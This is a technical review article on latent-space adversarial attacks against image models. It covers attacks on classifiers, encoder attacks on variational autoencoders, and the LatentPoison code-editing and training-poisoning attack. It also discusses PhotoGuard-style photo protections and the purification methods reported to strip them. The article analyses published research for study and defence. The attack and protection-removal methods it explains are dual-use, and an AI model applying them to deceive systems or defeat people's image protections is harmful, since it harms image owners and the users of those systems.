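# Latent-space adversarial attacks from 2017 to 2021: from variational autoencoders to feature distributions

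## What a latent representation is and what it means to attack one

A latent-space attack uses one of a neural network's internal representations to make the network fail. A network that processes images converts the pixels into intermediate lists of numbers before it produces an output. Researchers call these lists latent, or hidden, because they appear in neither the input nor the output. An ordinary attack alters the pixels and evaluates each change by its effect on the final output. The latent-space attacks of 2017 to 2021 also use an internal representation, but they differ in how they use it and in what kind of object "latent" refers to.

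### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The subject begins with image classifiers, networks that take an image $x$ and return a label $f(x)$. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that for every image they tried they could make a barely visible change that led the network to a wrong label. They posed the search as an optimisation problem. Given an image with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label $l$, find the smallest change $r$:

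$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The condition on the label is hard to optimise directly because labels are discrete and provide no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty, minimising $c|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r, l)$, where the loss is small when the network favours $l$. They varied the weight $c$ to find a nearby image that the network labelled $l$. They showed a set of altered pictures that AlexNet, a large classifier of photographs, labelled "ostrich" in every case. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale.

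The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier still labeled 51% of them correctly.

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a network errs although a human would judge it correctly. Human judgment is hard to compute, so most work substitutes a perturbation budget, a bound $\epsilon$ on some measure of the change to the pixels. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) covers attacks under three such measures: $L_0$, the number of pixels changed; $L_2$, the Euclidean length of the change; and $L_\infty$, the largest change to any one pixel.

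Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the problem round. They fixed the budget and asked which change within it raises the network's training loss $J$ the most. If the network behaves roughly like a linear function near $x$, the answer under $L_\infty$ takes one step:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the true label. The gradient gives the direction that raises the loss for each pixel, and the fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction. The method works because small changes add up across pixels. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, a linear unit's activation can shift by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$. On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, the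 method raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

The basic iterative method is a stronger version that repeats the step. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes it, the attacker takes many small sign steps and clips the image back to within $\epsilon$ of the original after each one. The loss need not come from the network's final output, so one way to use hidden layers in an attack is to compute the loss from them.

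### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives the label the attacker chose, and the targeted success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which that happens. To make a gradient method targeted, the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen label instead of raising the loss for the true one. This is a small change to the method, but targeted success is a much stricter test of an attack's strength. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. An untargeted attack can succeed by making the network confuse the two breeds, which is easy and fairly harmless.

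In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target network's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on their own network and uses it against another. Szegedy and colleagues had already measured this kind of transfer. Digits they altered against one small network caused a 20.3% error rate on a second, smaller one, while random noise of greater size caused no errors. In the opposite direction, the rate was only 6.6%. Much of the later interest in hidden layers comes from the hope of improving transfer.

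Adversarial training, the main defence, also dates from these first papers. The network learns from adversarial examples generated against it during training. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised the average of the loss on clean images and the loss on images altered by the sign method. Their deeper network's error rate on such altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the ones it still got wrong was 81.4%.

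### Codes and features

The word "latent" covers two kinds of object, and the first belongs to generative models, networks that produce images instead of labelling them.

The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, consists of two networks. The encoder takes an image $x$ and outputs a Gaussian distribution over codes, in the form of a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each coordinate. A latent code $z$ is one draw from it:

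$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and $\varepsilon$ is random noise (not the budget $\epsilon$). The decoder takes $z$ and outputs a distribution over images, whose mean can serve as the reconstruction. Training adjusts both networks together to minimise

$$D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]$$

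in which $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution, $p(x|z)$ the decoder's, and $p(z)$ a fixed standard Gaussian, the prior. The second term is the reconstruction error: it is small when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and for these Gaussians it has the closed form $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log\sigma_j^2 - 1)$. It reaches zero when every $\mu_j$ is 0 and every $\sigma_j$ is 1. On its own it would give all images the same code distribution, and the decoder could then tell none of them apart; the reconstruction term pushes the other way. The compromise packs the codes around the origin, so that a code drawn at random from the prior usually decodes to something plausible.

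Kingma and Welling treated the noise as a separate input so that $z$ would be a smooth function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which lets gradients pass from the code into the encoder during training. Gradients can also pass through the encoder to the pixels, so an attacker with white-box access can compute how each pixel affects the code.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) reaches a similar place without an encoder. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator $G$, which turns random noise $z$ into an image $G(z)$, against a discriminator $D$, which outputs the probability that an image came from the training data. The two networks pull one quantity in opposite directions:

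$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

With unlimited capacity, the contest ends when the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. "Adversarial" here refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples. The 2014 paper treats $z$ as input noise, but it also shows digits gradually turning into other digits as $z$ moves along a straight line between two values. The overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes the generator's input as a point in "a latent space". Since a plain GAN has no encoder, an attacker who wants to start from a particular photograph must first find a latent code from which the generator produces a similar image.

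The second kind of latent object is the hidden features of an ordinary classifier. A classifier is a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of activations from the list before it, and the last layer produces a score for each class. The hidden features $f_l(x)$ are the activations of layer $l$ for the input $x$. Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit, then did the same for random combinations of units, and found that the images in the second group had as much in common with one another as those in the first. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual units, which is a good reason for an attack on features to use the entire list of activations.

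An attacker who changes a code can turn it into a changed image with the decoder or generator that comes with it. A code also comes with a prior, which roughly indicates which codes are ordinary. A classifier's features have neither a decoder nor a prior. Overwriting $f_l(x)$ inside the network changes the rest of the computation but doesn't produce an image, and there may be no image within the budget that has those features. An attacker outside the network therefore has to find pixels that produce the desired features.

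A defender, by contrast, can change a network's activations at will while training it. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues generated adversarial examples for the output of each layer and used them to train the layers above. They reported improvements only with this method, and the examples from higher layers seemed the most useful. Goodfellow and colleagues had less success in their paper on the sign method, and concluded that perturbing the input was usually better. When activations have no upper limit, a network can make them so large that a perturbation of fixed size has little effect.

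### Four roles for a latent representation

A latent representation may be the destination of an attack. The attacker changes the pixels, within a budget, until the network's representation of the image comes close to a chosen one. In the feature-matching attack of Sabour and colleagues, as Wiyatno and colleagues set it out, the attacker picks a target image $x_t$ of another class and solves

$$\min_{x'} \|f_l(x') - f_l(x_t)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

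The formula contains no label. The altered image looks like $x$ while its features resemble those of $x_t$. Replacing $f_l$ with a VAE's encoder gives an encoder attack.

The attacker can also edit the representation itself by encoding an image, adding something to the latent code, and decoding the result. LatentPoison, a 2017 attack on VAEs, does this. A pixel budget is less useful here because a small change to the code can change many pixels at once. Whether the output is an adversarial example depends on how a person interprets the decoded image. The attacker also needs access to the code between the encoder and the decoder, which is a demanding assumption.

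An attacker can also search the latent space for a code $z$ such that $G(z)$ is a convincing image of one thing but a classifier labels it as another. This requires no original photograph, and the realism of the images depends on the generator instead of a perturbation budget. A later example is GLASSE, a 2023 framework that runs a genetic algorithm over the codes of a GAN. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), reports that GLASSE had an 82% success rate against outside classifiers.

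Finally, an attacker can use hidden features to compute the loss. The attacker still changes the pixels iteratively, but takes gradients from the network's intermediate layers as well as, or instead of, its output. These gradients only guide the changes, so the attacker doesn't have to reach a particular representation. LAFEAT (2021) is an attack of this type, and according to Guo and colleagues, it broke models hardened by adversarial training.

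The roles can overlap. The Feature Distribution Attack (FDA) of 2020 moves an image's features to a destination, the region where features of a target class typically lie, and computes its loss from a trained auxiliary classifier that takes the image's features as input.

### A history told in hindsight

Guo and colleagues group these works by period. They place the foundations in 2017 to 2019. These include LatentPoison and AdvGAN++, which uses a GAN to make adversarial examples from latent features. They also include feature-space perturbations, which pull an image's features towards a target class so that the attack transfers to other models. The first defence from this period, Latent Adversarial Defence, trains on examples made by pushing features along the classifier's decision boundaries. From 2019 to 2021, Guo and colleagues see a turn to feature distributions and to semantic edits,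 which change properties such as shape or colour. This second period includes FDA, LAFEAT and two forms of adversarial training in the hidden layers. They describe the beginning as a "paradigm shift" away from pixels, and the development as a whole as an evolution from simple changes in VAE and GAN codes to finer semantic control.

This claim, made years afterwards, is that the later works grew out of the earlier ones, and a shared vocabulary is not enough to support it. A later work should also adopt the earlier one's objective, try to fix its weakness, or at least be compared with it. The dates in the survey's reference list give some cause for doubt. Of the four works in the first period, only LatentPoison dates from 2017. The other three are from 2019, as is one of the two training methods that the survey places in the second period. The best candidate for real descent is the step from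 feature-space perturbations to FDA, because Nathan Inkawhich is the first author of both papers. The starting date is also doubtful, because Szegedy and colleagues were generating adversarial examples for hidden layers in 2013.

The survey by Guo and colleagues also uses "latent" in both senses. They define latent-space attacks by the representations in a model's hidden layers, but their diagram of the general method shows an encoder, a perturbed code and a decoder. This fits LatentPoison but leaves out any attack that only uses a classifier's features. They also write that latent perturbations generally transfer better between networks than perturbations computed in input space, because different networks learn similar high-level features. The two papers they cite for this are Inkawhich's, and both study the hidden features of classifiers, so neither is evidence that an edit to a VAE's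 code would transfer.

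## Changing an image so that a variational autoencoder encodes another

An encoder attack alters an image slightly so that a VAE gives it the latent code of a different image. The decoder receives only the code, so it reconstructs the other image. Because the attacker changes only pixels, the attack doesn't fit Guo and colleagues' definition, in which latent-space attacks work on internal representations "rather than modifying raw inputs".

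### The compression threat

*Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes how someone could be harmed when a VAE reconstructs the wrong picture. In its scenario, two people share a trained VAE to save bandwidth when exchanging pictures. The sender encodes each picture and transmits only the code, which the receiver decodes. An attacker can't tamper with the transmitted data but has a copy of the VAE. He puts a doctored picture of a kitten on a web page, and the sender encodes it and transmits the code. The receiver's decoder then produces a request to send money to the attacker's bank account.

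The sender and the receiver can also be the same party at different times. For example, if a surveillance system compresses its video before analysing it, an attacker could control what the system analyses. *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) replaces the kitten example with a contract that is changed into a different contract between sender and receiver.

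Kos and colleagues stated the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{x^*} L(x, x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{oracle}\big(\text{dec}(\text{enc}(x^*))\big) = y_t$$

where $L$ measures the change to the image, $y_t$ is the class the attacker wants the receiver to see, and the oracle is a reliable judge of what a picture shows. In practice the judge is a classifier that the attacker trains, or the attacker's own eyes if a single success is enough.

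The attacker needs white-box access to the VAE and a few examples of the target class. The VAE must also be able to reconstruct both the original and the target kinds of picture. A VAE trained only on kittens, for example, probably has no code that decodes to a legible bank request. The scenario therefore needs a general-purpose compressor, whereas the models in the experiments compress digits, house numbers or faces. Kos and colleagues pointed to neural compression schemes that others had proposed, but they didn't attack any of them. Their experiments also feed the altered pixels directly into the encoder, while a website might well resize or recompress a picture first.

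### Two papers within months

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) published the same idea in December 2016, in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*. Kos and colleagues say in a footnote that this was shortly after their own early drafts had appeared; their paper followed in February 2017. Each group wrote that it knew of no earlier attack of this kind, and both named the feature-matching attack of Sabour and colleagues as the closest earlier work. The idea therefore passed from classifier features to VAE codes, although the history that Guo and colleagues give starts with the codes.

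Tabacof and colleagues first tried to change the image until the decoder's output matched the target. This only blurred the reconstruction. They then aimed at the code, which is the narrowest point of the network, and solved

$$\min_{d} \; \Delta(z_a, z_t) + C\|d\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L \le x+d \le U$$

Here $d$ is the change to the image $x$, and $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest pixel values. The encoder gives the altered image the code distribution $z_a$ and the target image the distribution $z_t$. The weight $C$ sets the price of changing pixels. For the distance $\Delta$ they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which worked better on VAEs than the ordinary distance between codes. For two Gaussians with independent coordinates, and with the altered image's distribution first, it is

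$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left( \frac{(\mu_{a,j}-\mu_{t,j})^2 + \sigma_{a,j}^2}{\sigma_{t,j}^2} - 1 - \log\frac{\sigma_{a,j}^2}{\sigma_{t,j}^2} \right)$$

A given gap between the two means adds more to the attack's loss where the target's $\sigma$ is small, so the attack gives the most weight to the coordinates that the encoder determines most precisely for the target image.

### How far the pixels must move

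The more steeply the code responds to the pixels, the smaller the change an attacker needs. Suppose the code is a single number, $z = w \cdot x$, and the attacker must move it by 2. A change $d$ moves the code by $w \cdot d$, which is at most $|w||d|$ and reaches that value when $d$ points along $w$. The smallest sufficient change therefore has length $2/|w|$, which is 0.4 if $|w| = 5$ and 2 if $|w| = 1$.

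In this example, the pixel change needed is also proportional to how far the latent code has to move. When the code has many coordinates, the attacker has to bring all of them to their targets at once, and shifting the combinations that respond least to the pixels takes the largest pixel changes. An attack on a classifier, by contrast, only has to raise one class's score above the others.

Real encoders aren't linear, but Tabacof and colleagues measured something close to this proportionality. Their VAEs had 20 latent coordinates for MNIST digits and 100 for SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers. They drew 25 random pairs of original and target images and ran each attack with 100 values of $C$, from $2^{-20}$ to $2^{20}$. For every run they recorded how much the input had changed and how far the reconstruction still was from the target. They also tried a fixed bound on each pixel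 but found it too restrictive, because the reconstructions stayed visibly different from the targets.

Distortions of the size that fools classifiers left the reconstructions almost unchanged. Beyond that size, making the reconstruction more similar to the target required a proportional increase in distortion, until the altered image's code essentially equalled the target's and further distortion brought no further gain. Tuning $C$ by hand produced a compromise for some pairs of images, in which the reconstruction approached the target and the input still resembled the original. Tabacof and colleagues had hoped to find a point where a small extra distortion would suddenly bring the reconstruction much closer to the target, but they found none.

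They did find such a jump when they attacked classifiers on the same data, where the probability of the wrong class rose sharply within a narrow range of distortion. But the logit, the score before the network converts it into a probability, again had a nearly linear relation to the distortion. In a two-class case, a logit that rises steadily from −4 to 4 takes the probability from about 2% to about 98%, and most of that rise happens near the middle. A classifier's last step therefore turns a gradual shift into an abrupt change of label, whereas a decoder's output changes gradually with the code. This is a good explanation for why autoencoders looked so much harder to attack, and it implies that the difference depends partly on how success is defined.

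### Three losses for one encoder

Kos and colleagues compared three ways to steer the image. All three minimise

$$\lambda L(x, x^*) + \mathcal{L}(x^*)$$

and differ only in the second term. They attacked VAEs and VAE-GANs, which add a GAN's discriminator to the training of the decoder, but reported mostly on VAE-GANs because these reconstruct images better. Their data were MNIST, SVHN and CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity faces, which they scaled to 64 by 64 pixels. The codes had 50, 1,024 and 2,048 coordinates respectively. For SVHN that is a third of the number of pixel values, so the bottleneck was not very narrow. They used the encoder's mean $\mu$ as the code instead of drawing a random sample, and found in a separate check that sampling usually made little visible difference.

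The classifier attack begins with the VAE's weights frozen. The attacker trains a small classifier that takes codes as input and predicts labels, and then changes the image until this classifier assigns its code to the target class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}} = \text{cross-entropy}\big(f_{\text{class}}(\text{enc}(x^*)),\, y_t\big)$$

Adding a classifier makes every existing attack on classifiers available. On MNIST the added classifier was 98.05% accurate on ordinary digits. The attack almost always fooled it, and for eight of the ten target digits, every altered image received the target label. But the decoder often produced something other than the target. With 4 as the target, none of the reconstructions counted as a 4, and most looked like a 5. Kos and colleagues attributed this to codes far from those of any training image, which the classifier labels with confidence but the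 decoder can't turn into a plausible picture. The region that a classifier labels as 4 can extend well beyond the codes of real 4s, and the auxiliary classifier in FDA could have the same weakness.

The VAE-loss attack aims at the output. The attacker chooses a target image $x_t$, computes its reconstruction $\hat{x}_t$ once, and puts it into the VAE's own training loss in place of the input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} = D_{KL}\big(q(z|x^*)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \text{reconstruction error}(\hat{x}_t, \hat{x}^*)$$

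The first term is the same as in training, and the second pulls the altered image's reconstruction $\hat{x}^*$ towards the target's reconstruction. Each optimisation step has to run the decoder as well as the encoder, which makes the attack slow.

The latent attack leaves the decoder out. It compares the altered image's code directly with a target code:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} = \| z_t - \text{enc}(x^*) \|_2$$

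This attack is the same as that of Tabacof and colleagues, except that it uses Euclidean distance instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Euclidean distance weights every coordinate equally, which Kos and colleagues justified by assuming that the latent space is approximately Euclidean. An untargeted version, which pushed the code as far as possible from its original position, usually failed because the distance has no upper limit.

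All these results depend on many steps of optimisation. Kos and colleagues also combined the one-step fast gradient sign method with the VAE loss and examined 100 digits from each model. None of the plain VAE's reconstructions changed class, and only two of the VAE-GAN's did.

To judge thousands of attacks automatically, they encoded and decoded the altered image, encoded the result again, and had the added classifier label the second code. One score counts every reconstruction whose label differs from the original digit's, and a stricter one counts only those that received the target label. The extra pass filters out many cases in which the attack fools the classifier but not the decoder. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues objected that this method needs labelled data and tests whether the reconstruction belongs to the right class rather than whether it looks like the target image.

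### One image's code or the average of a class

The target code $z_t$ can come from one image or from many. Kos and colleagues tried both a random image of the target class and the mean code of all training images in that class. Using a mean gives the attacker more control. For example, an attacker who wants a digit with a particular slant but has no such image can average the codes of digits that slant more and less. Using the mean is also an early case of targeting a summary of a class instead of one example, although the mean doesn't capture how the codes spread around it.

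They judged the two variants similarly effective, but their MNIST results are less even than that suggests. With a single image as the target, attacks towards 0, 2 and 6 always or almost always reached the target class, whatever the starting digit, while attacks towards 8 never did. With mean codes, which don't rely on the choice of one image, the success rate towards 8 ranged from 12% to 100% depending on the starting digit. The most likely reason for the difference is that the randomly chosen 8 was a poor target, since most of the reconstructions had changed class without becoming an 8.

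One of their comparisons on MNIST is unreliable. They reported that the latent attack and the VAE-loss attack gave identical results when both aimed at the same images, and considered this natural because only the loss differed. The two tables agree to the second decimal for all 90 combinations of digits. Two different losses are unlikely to produce that, and the same table was more plausibly printed twice. Other tables in the paper support the weaker claim that both attacks work well on MNIST.

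### Whether the latent attack is the best of the three

Kos and colleagues concluded that the latent attack "consistently gives the best results". They compared the mean $L_2$ change to the image and the seconds needed to make 1,000 adversarial examples.

| Attack | MNIST: change | MNIST: seconds | SVHN: change | SVHN: seconds | CelebA: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 277 | 1.77 | 274 | not run |
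| VAE loss | 3.68 | 734 | 2.36 | 895 | 8.98 |
| Latent | 2.96 | 236 | 2.80 | 242 | 9.78 |

On MNIST the claim holds, as the latent attack made the smallest change and was the fastest. On SVHN it made the largest change, but this counts little against it because the other two attacks mostly failed there, and a small change matters only if the attack works. Kos and colleagues found no effective setting for the classifier attack on SVHN. By their count, about 85 of 100 reconstructions from the latent attack were convincing zeros, against about 5 of 100 from the VAE-loss attack. CelebA is the exception. Kos and colleagues wrote that the VAE-loss attack gave even better results than the latent attack on these face images, and it also made a smaller change. "Consistently" is therefore wrong for the quality of the results, though the latent attack was always faster than the VAE-loss attack where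 they timed both.

The weight $\lambda$ makes the comparison harder to interpret. Kos and colleagues reported one value for each attack and dataset, and on SVHN they used 10 for both the latent and the VAE-loss attack. The two losses are on different scales, so the same weight can balance a small change against a good match differently in each attack.

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem by testing 51 weights for each of 20 image pairs. They plotted input distortion against remaining distance to the target and measured the area under the curve. A score of 0 means the attack succeeds without distorting the input, and 100 means the model resists completely, so lower scores indicate stronger attacks. Against a plain VAE on MNIST, the latent attack scored 27 and the output attack 35. Both scored 19 on SVHN. On CelebA, the output attack was stronger, scoring 27 against the latent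 attack's 31. Against a convolutional VAE, the latent attack was again stronger on MNIST and the output attack on CelebA, and the two nearly tied on SVHN.

These results agree with the remark about faces by Kos and colleagues, but they cast doubt on the large gap on SVHN, which may come from the choice of weight or from the different models. They also correct the 2016 paper, in which Tabacof and Valle, who worked on both papers, reported that attacking the output failed. The output attack was stronger on all three datasets against DRAW, a VAE that builds an image in repeated steps, when the model took 16 steps. It makes sense for an attacker with time to spare to try both the latent and output attacks.

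None of the encoder attacks was invisible. On MNIST the latent attack changed pixels by 0.105 on average (the root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1), while changes of about 0.06 had reduced a digit classifier's accuracy to zero in 2013. Random noise as strong as the adversarial changes didn't alter the reconstructions much. In a sample of 12 attacks on SVHN with 0 as the target, 11 reconstructions were zeros. But two of the altered inputs already looked like zeros to Kos and colleagues, and two more could be read as either digit, so at most eight attacks clearly succeeded. In 2018 Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues still found no attack that reconstructed the target well without immediately visible distortion.

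### Protecting photographs from diffusion models

The encoder attack found its main use in the hands of people who want to protect pictures. A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, generates and edits images inside a VAE's latent space. To edit a photograph, it encodes the picture, adds noise to the code, removes the noise step by step under the guidance of a text prompt, and decodes the result. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, proposed that owners alter their photographs before publishing them so that this process breaks down. Their method, PhotoGuard, includes an encoder attack:

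$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{targ}}\|_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the diffusion model's encoder and $z_{\text{targ}}$ is, for example, the encoding of a plain grey image. This is the 2017 latent attack with a fixed limit on the size of the change to the image instead of a penalty on it.

The owner of a photograph has a much easier task than the attacker in the compression scenario, who has to make the kitten decode to a particular, convincing message. The owner only needs the photograph to come out badly when someone edits it. Even a partial shift of the code helps with that, so the proportional trade-off that Tabacof and colleagues found is less of an obstacle.

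Salman and colleagues tested PhotoGuard on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with 60 edits. They compared edits of protected and unprotected photographs by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which increases as two sets of images become less alike. The FID was 82.57 with random noise of the same strength and 130.6 with the encoder attack. Sixty images are few for this measure, but structural similarity was also lower with the attack, at 0.58 compared with 0.75 for random noise. The edits still followed the prompt. When the prompt was for two men at a wedding, the edited image showed the men in wedding suits but had visible flaws.

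A stronger variant, the diffusion attack, targets the final output and reached an FID of 167.6. In Salman and colleagues' example, it also suppressed the suits. But computing gradients through the repeated denoising steps took more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics card had, so they used only a few of the steps. The encoder attack needs little computation for the same reason that the latent attack was fast in 2017, and *MIRAGE* (2026) cites computational demands as the reason later protections concentrated on the encoder. Another reason to target the encoder is that, according to *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023), attacks on latent diffusion models mainly exploit it, while the denoising network is robust. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) still uses PhotoGuard's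 encoder attack as a baseline.

The protection may not last after an image is published. Within months, *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) showed that saving a PhotoGuard image as an ordinary JPEG let an editor keep the original subject and follow the prompt again. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which makes up much of the perturbation.

Results from 2026 are worse for the protectors. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, ran 2,100 edits on images with six kinds of protection, including PhotoGuard. They first purified each image by passing it through a generative model of a different design from the one the protector had optimised against. This reduced the FID of the later edits by 50–70% compared with edits of unpurified images. They also explained why failure to transfer is more serious here than in classification.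 A perturbation that doesn't transfer to another classifier has no effect there, but a generative model that doesn't respond to the perturbation can rebuild the picture without it. Any editor can then alter the cleaned copy, including the one the protection was designed to block.

Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, weakened or removed six protections without any special tool, by giving ordinary image models a prompt such as "Denoise the image". The six included Mist, which protects artists' styles, but not PhotoGuard. When a generator was trained on Mist-protected pictures in Van Gogh's style, an automatic classifier ranked Van Gogh among the three likeliest styles for 1.3% of the generated images. Denoising raised this to 74.6%, but the classifier ranked Van Gogh first for only 4.1%, so the imitation was far from complete.

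UnGANable, another of the six, is closer to an encoder attack because it alters a face so that attempts to recover the face's latent code in a GAN give the wrong code. Pleimling and colleagues tried to strengthen it by including their denoiser in the loop that computes the perturbation. They tested the new version on 17 images whose protection they had already removed, and it held for only 17% of them, about three.

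Some newer protections reportedly work better. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes one that targets features inside the denoising network and claims that it survives noise, blur, JPEG compression, resizing and super-resolution. The purifiers of 2026 are a harder test because they regenerate the whole picture. Transfer to other models has improved only modestly. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) adds a component to an existing protection. In one test on an editing model that the protector had not used, this raised a perceptual measure of damage to the edit from 0.3457 to 0.3673.

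The encoder attack relies on the attacker knowing the encoder and on the altered pixels reaching it intact. The compression scenario assumes both. Someone who protects a photograph, however, cannot control what happens to it after publication, and *MIRAGE* points out that most of the strongest editing models are available only through interfaces that do not expose their weights.

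## Editing the latent code itself

In the compression scenario of Kos and colleagues, the attacker alters a picture before the sender encodes it. In *LatentPoison* (Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta, 2017), the attacker instead alters the code as it travels from the encoder to the decoder. In both cases, the attacker wants the receiver to see a picture of a different class.

### One vector for almost every code

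The pictures are CelebA faces, labelled 1 for smiling and 0 for not smiling, and the VAE compresses each into 200 numbers. The attacker learns a single vector $\Delta z$. He adds it to the codes of one class and subtracts it from the codes of the other. To find it, he minimises

$$J_z = \text{BCE}(1-y,\, \tilde{y}) + \|\Delta z\|_p$$

Here $y$ is the picture's true label and $\tilde{y}$ is a classifier's output, between 0 and 1, for the picture decoded from the edited code. BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which is small when $\tilde{y}$ is close to the opposite label. The second term keeps the edit small. With $p=2$ it penalises the edit's Euclidean length, and with $p=1$ it penalises the sum of the absolute changes, which favours edits to only a few coordinates.

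A constant edit vector that is large enough to flip every face moves some faces much further than they need. Suppose a face counts as smiling when the score $a \cdot z$ is positive, and three unsmiling faces score −1, −2 and −4. An edit that adds 3 to the score moves them to 2, 1 and −1, so only the first two now count as smiling. Flipping the third takes an edit of more than 4, which pushes the first face above 3, well past the boundary at 0.

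In the same example, if $a = (3, 4)$, the shortest edit that adds 3 is $(0.36, 0.48)$, while the edit with the smallest $L_1$ penalty is $(0, 0.75)$. The $L_1$ edit leaves the first coordinate unchanged but moves the second further.

Creswell and colleagues argue that adding to the latent code works because a VAE's latent space is nearly linear, meaning that codes on the line between two images' codes decode to a smooth transition between the images. They also tried multiplying each coordinate by a learned factor, which worked less well. Multiplication can swap the classes only if their codes have opposite signs in some coordinate, and VAE training doesn't ensure that.

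Researchers already used such vectors to edit faces. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) subtracts the mean code of images without an attribute from the mean code of images with it, then adds the difference to other codes. *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) applies this to CelebA under the name "smile vector", and *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) adds and subtracts a smiling vector in a VAE. Creswell and colleagues cite none of the three. They contributed the attacker and a vector learned from a classifier's response instead of from class means. In CelebA, 42% of the faces labelled male are smiling, compared with 58% of the others, and this imbalance affected the first smile vectors in *Sampling Generative Networks*. A vector trained to change a smile classifier's output could likewise change other features of the face.

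Creswell and colleagues tested three settings. In the independent setting, the attacker learns $\Delta z$ for a VAE that has already been trained without labels. In the poisoning setting, the attacker learns $\Delta z$ while the VAE is still training. The third setting adds class labels to the poisoning, so the VAE also learns to produce reconstructions that a classifier labels correctly. This should separate the two classes more clearly in the latent space. Both poisoning settings assume that the attacker takes part in training the model, which is a much stronger assumption than access to a channel.

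Creswell and colleagues say that the attacker needs only the codes and a classifier's output, not the VAE's parameters. This is doubtful while the attacker is still learning the vector to add to the codes. The loss depends on the decoded picture, and minimising it usually means passing gradients back through the decoder. An attacker without the weights would have to estimate those gradients from many queries, and Creswell and colleagues report no such experiment. The attacker also has to know which class each code belongs to, since adding the smile direction to a face that is already smiling only strengthens the smile. Once the vector is learned, though, each attack takes only one addition.

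### The smile experiment

Creswell and colleagues kept only 100 of the faces for testing. They scored every attack with a single classifier that had not been used to learn the vectors. For the $L_2$ penalty, the table gives this classifier's confidence in the class that each group of pictures should show.

| Setting | Edit | Same faces, before | Same faces, after | Unedited faces of the new class |
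|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | into smile | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Independent | into no smile | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Poisoning | into smile | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Poisoning | into no smile | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Poisoning with labels | into smile | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Poisoning with labels | into no smile | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The edits clearly change the class. Creswell and colleagues don't report what share of faces flipped, but if these scores are averages, we can calculate the largest share that could have failed. A face that failed to flip scores at most 0.5, so it falls at least 0.5 short of certainty. An average of 0.98 is only 0.02 short, so at most about 4% of faces can have failed. For an average of 0.95, the limit is 10%.

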